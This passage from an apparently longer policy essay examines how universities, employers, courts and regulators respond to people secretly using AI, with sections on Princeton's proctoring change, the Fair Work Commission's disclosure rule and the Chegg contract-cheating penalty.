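Princeton's honour code depended on students reporting each other, and few did. In a 2025 survey of final-year students, 44.6% knew of a violation they had not reported (WHYY, *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*), and only 0.4% had reported one (AACRAO, *Princeton introduces proctoring, changing century-old honor code*). That means about one in a hundred students who knew of a violation reported it. About 30% of respondents admitted to cheating (Shibu, 2026, *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years*).

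Jarrett and Gordin give several reasons why reporting failed. Students had to watch for cheating while taking the exam themselves, and a student who consults an AI tool on a small device is harder to spot than one who copies from a neighbour. Students also feared that classmates would shame them on social media or publish their private details, so many reported anonymously. The committee found anonymous reports hard to follow up.

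Princeton's faculty voted almost unanimously on 11 May 2026 to supervise all in-class exams, Bonette (2026) reports in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*. Since 1 July, instructors have sat in the room as witnesses. They don't interrupt anyone but report what they see to the student committee, which still decides the cases. Students still sign the honour pledge. In a student survey, most favoured the change or didn't mind, while a sizeable minority objected that the honour code was an agreement based on mutual trust. In September The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) showed AI cases rising, which could reflect more cheating, more reporting or both.

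Stanford moved more gradually. Its Faculty Senate first backed a right to "reasonable proctoring" of in-person exams (Stanford University, *Faculty Senate approves changes to Honor Code, Judicial Charter*), and the university then studied the question for several years. Since 1 September 2026, any instructor there has been allowed but not required to supervise in-person assessments (Stanford University, *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring*, 2026).

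Both universities kept their honour codes but stopped relying on them alone. They could do this because an exam lasts a few hours in one room. It would be harder with an analyst's monthly report, which takes a week and is often written partly at home.

### Would colleagues speak up?

Reporting appears to work much better in firms than at Princeton. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about frauds they have investigated. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Tips exposed 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%, so employees' tips alone uncovered almost a quarter of the cases.

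Organisations with a hotline or other formal way to report fraud had a median loss of $100,000, and their frauds lasted a median of 11 months. Organisations without one had a median loss of $150,000 and a median duration of 17 months. But a firm that sets up a hotline probably has better accounting too, and the data includes only discovered frauds.

Secret delegation gives colleagues much less to notice than fraud does. A bookkeeper who pays invented suppliers leaves invoices that someone may question, and a cheated customer complains. If an analyst's AI agent gets the figures right, nobody loses money and the report arrives on time. A colleague might notice that the analyst can't explain a chart, but many honest people forget the details of their own charts.

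Asking staff to report each other's AI use could also do damage. Colleagues who now swap advice about agents would stop talking about them, and some would use the rule against rivals. A reporting channel makes more sense for problems that colleagues and clients can see, such as padded invoices, confidential files on private accounts, or a figure that nobody can explain.

Peer norms look more promising, given McCabe and Treviño's finding about perceived cheating. The norm would have to be about openness rather than AI use itself, because a team that admires heavy AI users may still not say how much the agents do. A manager could start by attaching a note to their own presentations saying what an agent did. If analysts see that such notes are routine and that nobody suffers for writing one, leaving them out will seem odd.

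### Company codes of conduct

Most large firms already have a written code of conduct, but having one doesn't prevent fraud. In ACFE's study, 88% of the defrauded organisations had a code. They had lower losses and caught frauds sooner than those without one, so a code may still limit the damage, though well-run firms may simply be more likely to have one.

Studies disagree about whether codes in general work. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies. About a third found that codes worked, about a third found no significant relationship with behaviour, and most of the rest found weak or mixed effects.

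How a firm applies its code seems to matter more than having one. McCabe, Treviño and Butterfield (1996), in *The Influence of Collegiate and Corporate Codes of Conduct*, surveyed business people who had graduated from two colleges, one with an honour code. Those whose employers had codes admitted less unethical behaviour, and they admitted less still where the employer implemented the code more strongly. The behaviour was self-reported, so respondents may have understated it. Still, a sentence about AI deep in a handbook that staff signed in their first week will probably change very little.

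### A signature with consequences

Signing a statement with each report could change what an analyst stands to lose by hiding an agent. In the earlier example, hiding the agent saved the analyst 38 hours a month, while the expected loss was about 19 hours, given a 2% monthly chance of discovery.

Suppose a signed lie makes dismissal easier and a good reference unlikely, so that the analyst would need a year instead of six months to find an equally good job. The expected monthly loss doubles to about 38 hours, which cancels out the whole gain. However, signing does not raise the chance of discovery. If that chance is only 0.5% a month, the expected loss is about 10 hours and the analyst still gains by hiding the agent.

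The signature also helps an employer that has to prove a case. It shows that there was a rule and that the analyst knew about it, and a false statement shows why the manager was mistaken. The employer still has to prove that an agent did the work.

### Who requires disclosure

Disclosure rules differ mainly in who has to be told. Newspapers with such rules usually promise to tell readers, but few of the articles that the newspaper audit flagged as AI-written mentioned AI. A promise to readers also doesn't require a freelancer to tell the editor.

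The British Cabinet Office's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024) gave government buyers sample questions about whether bidders had used AI to write their bids. Buyers were to treat the answers as information and not score them, which removes one reason to lie. Buyers learn little from these answers about who will write the report that the government later pays for, so they have to ask about that separately.

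Freelance platforms mostly leave the question of AI use to the client and freelancer. In a dispute, Fiverr, for example, looks at what the client said about AI, so a client who says nothing about it in the brief has a weaker complaint.

Courts have gone furthest, because a false citation can mislead a judge. In April 2026 the Federal Court of Australia issued a practice note on generative AI that includes disclosure obligations (barnoldlaw, *GenAI*, 2026). The Fair Work Commission's rule for employment disputes, in force since October, is more detailed.

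### The Fair Work Commission's rule

The commission's workload grew by more than 70% in three years. About 40% of the applicants it surveyed had used AI to prepare or manage their case (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*). Those who accepted AI's answers without question tended to overestimate their chances.

The rule binds workers and employers alike. The final version, summarised in Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026), has three requirements:

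1. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document must say when and how.
2. They must check that the document is correct and relevant.
3. Witnesses must make sure that their statements are truthful accounts of what they themselves know, in their own words.

The first requirement became stricter during consultation. The March draft, Fair Work Commission's *Guidance Note* (2026), would have accepted a single sentence saying that AI had been used, and Fair Work Commission's *Example GenAI section for Commission forms* (2026) had a yes-or-no box. Because so many applicants use AI, a "yes" would have given the Commission little information. A description of how they used it at least distinguishes someone who had a speech transcribed from someone who had the whole argument written. Applicants don't have to declare AI used only for spelling, grammar or formatting, according to Wolters Kluwer's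 *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026), which keeps trivial uses out of the declarations.

The draft also required users to make sure that every case and article they cited existed and supported the point, and that every quotation was accurate. They could not do this by asking an AI system, because it may confirm things that are false. Elachi and colleagues write that the final version also requires a person to do the checking and the document to state that the checks are complete. Lawyers and other professional representatives must link to every case they cite, so the other side can check it in seconds.

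If a party breaks the disclosure rule, the commission can give the document less weight, order the party to pay costs or dismiss the case. Knowingly giving false information is a crime punishable by up to 12 months in prison. A party loses nothing by disclosing, because the commission then judges the document on its merits as usual.

Australia's Fair Work Commission holds people responsible for what AI writes for them. In August 2026 it ordered Sadnan Khan, a former Aldi employee, to pay A$1,230 towards the company's costs. Dynamic Business reports that he was three days short of the six months' employment required for an unfair dismissal claim, and that his AI-drafted submissions argued for the wrong date even after repeated warnings. The commission said he was responsible for assessing whether he was eligible.

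Enforcement will be difficult. Byrnes, a lawyer quoted by HR Leader, said some applicants flatly deny using AI even when it is obvious to the commission. It is also too early to know whether the rule has made documents more accurate, as Campbell's *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers* (2026) appeared on the day the rule took effect.

The requirement to check citations is useful even when a party breaks the requirement to disclose AI use. A party who lies about AI but checks every citation has done the commission little harm, and an opponent can expose an invented case without proving who invented it. An employer gets the same benefit by holding the analyst responsible for the figures, whether or not an agent produced them.

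### What the analyst could write

A statement such as "AI was used in preparing this report" covers both a corrected comma and a report that the analyst never wrote. "AI-assisted" is worse, because a manager will probably imagine something modest. A usable statement covers what the agent did, what the analyst did, what the analyst checked and how, and what remains unchecked. For the July report it might read:

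> An agent collected the figures, drew the charts and wrote the first draft of every section. I checked all the totals against the sales database and rewrote the section on the north. I have not checked the explanation for the fall in garden furniture sales.

The last sentence may be the most valuable because it shows the manager the weakest part of the report. It also takes some courage to write, and if the manager responds by criticising the analyst, the analyst will not write such a sentence again.

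A disclosure rule needs a threshold, because if staff must declare every use of AI, they will paste in the same sentence each time and managers will stop reading it. One workable rule is that analysts declare any part of a report they did not write or work out themselves, except for spelling and grammar corrections. The manager doesn't need the analyst's instructions to the agent, which may contain private matters. Asking for the hours saved would discourage honest answers unless the firm has already agreed to share that time with staff.

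Disclosing agent use also carries the social penalty described earlier, and one person's statement stands out if nobody else writes one. Requiring every analyst to fill in a disclosure field, including those who used no agent, makes disclosing less conspicuous.

### Amnesties

Under a new disclosure rule, honest disclosure may reveal that someone was already hiding their use of an agent. If an analyst discloses using an agent for the August report, the manager may ask why July's report looked the same but had no disclosure, and the analyst can avoid that question by lying again.

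An amnesty would promise not to punish past silence if staff disclose by a certain date. Voluntary confessions are otherwise rare, and exposed only about 1% of the frauds in ACFE's study. No one seems to have tested an amnesty for AI use, but tax authorities have offered them for decades. In *Amazing Grace*, a laboratory experiment by Alm, McKee and Beck (1990), compliance fell after a tax amnesty unless stricter enforcement followed. People may expect another amnesty if the first has no consequences, so a firm would do better to offer only one, together with the new signed statements.

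Forgiveness alone may not persuade many people to disclose, because an analyst who does could still lose the 38 free hours a month. The firm would also have to say what will happen to the saved time and to jobs, at least for the next year or so.

An amnesty also needs limits. It could cover failing to mention an agent, but not billing false hours. Data leaks are harder, because the firm urgently needs to know which files went to which service, and staff won't say if they expect to be dismissed. The firm could offer leniency for careless uploads that staff report promptly. A consulting firm can't forgive anything on behalf of a client who paid for a consultant's own work, so it may have to tell the client what it learns.

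### Outlawing the supplier

Governments have tried to stop contract cheating by banning the businesses that sell it. A 2020 Australian law prohibits providing, offering or arranging an academic cheating service for students in higher education. Parliament deliberately left universities to deal with students under their own procedures, as Lenehan (2026) explains in *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc*, the first judgment to penalise a company under this law. A 2022 act made it an offence in England to provide, arrange or advertise such services.

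Chegg, an American company, sold subscriptions to a site where students posted questions and experts answered them. It had an honour code, reminded students of it with every question, and trained its experts to look for words such as "exam". Yet in 2021 and 2022 the experts answered three assessed tasks from Monash University, including an exam on the day it took place. One student handed in an answer with the same errors as the expert's. TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws* reports that in March 2026 the Federal Court ordered Chegg to pay a A$500,000 penalty and A$150,000 in costs. The maximum penalty was A$1.665 million, according to Information Age's *Study site Chegg fined $500k for helping Aussies cheat*.

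The case took almost four years from the last offence to the judgment, even though Chegg admitted the breaches. The regulator can act faster against websites. In 2021 it won the first order blocking access to cheating sites (Kelcey, Hammond and Lane, 2021, *Stop that site!*).

Nobody seems to have measured whether banning the sale of essays has led fewer students to buy them, and no one appears to have reported a prosecution under the English act. Sellers appear to have adapted. TEQSA's *Sector alert* (2026) warned in February that cheating services were approaching students in person on Australian campuses and collecting their contact details. A ban may still deter some students and remove the advertisements that make the trade look respectable.

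The Australian law would be hard to apply to AI companies, even for students' essays. It defines a cheating service as the provision or undertaking of "work", which Lenehan interpreted as a person's intellectual labour rather than the product of it. No person at an AI company does intellectual labour on a particular student's essay, so the definition seems not to fit. However, the case concerned human experts, and Lenehan did not have to decide about software.

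Bans face an even more basic difficulty at work. An essay company can usually tell that a student has to do the task alone, because the request includes a course code and a number of marks. An AI company that receives a table of sales figures and a request for a report can't tell whether the analyst's manager knows. Employees can use the same subscription to correct their grammar, write reports with permission or write them in secret. Employers are among the main customers, and most of them would oppose a ban on the product.

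Legislators could instead target products advertised for deceiving employers, such as software that simulates keyboard activity, with a law modelled on England's ban on advertising cheating services. That would make activity harder to fake, but the analyst's agent is an ordinary product and would remain on sale.

An employer can ban staff or freelancers from using agents. A written ban would have helped the insurance company that lost its case in Beijing, though freelancers tend to respond to bans by not disclosing their use of agents. Bans are easiest to justify for work like the therapist's, where the client is paying for a person's attention. A ban on using agents for the monthly report would apply to an analyst who would have disclosed the agent and checked its figures, and the firm would still have to catch an analyst who hides it.
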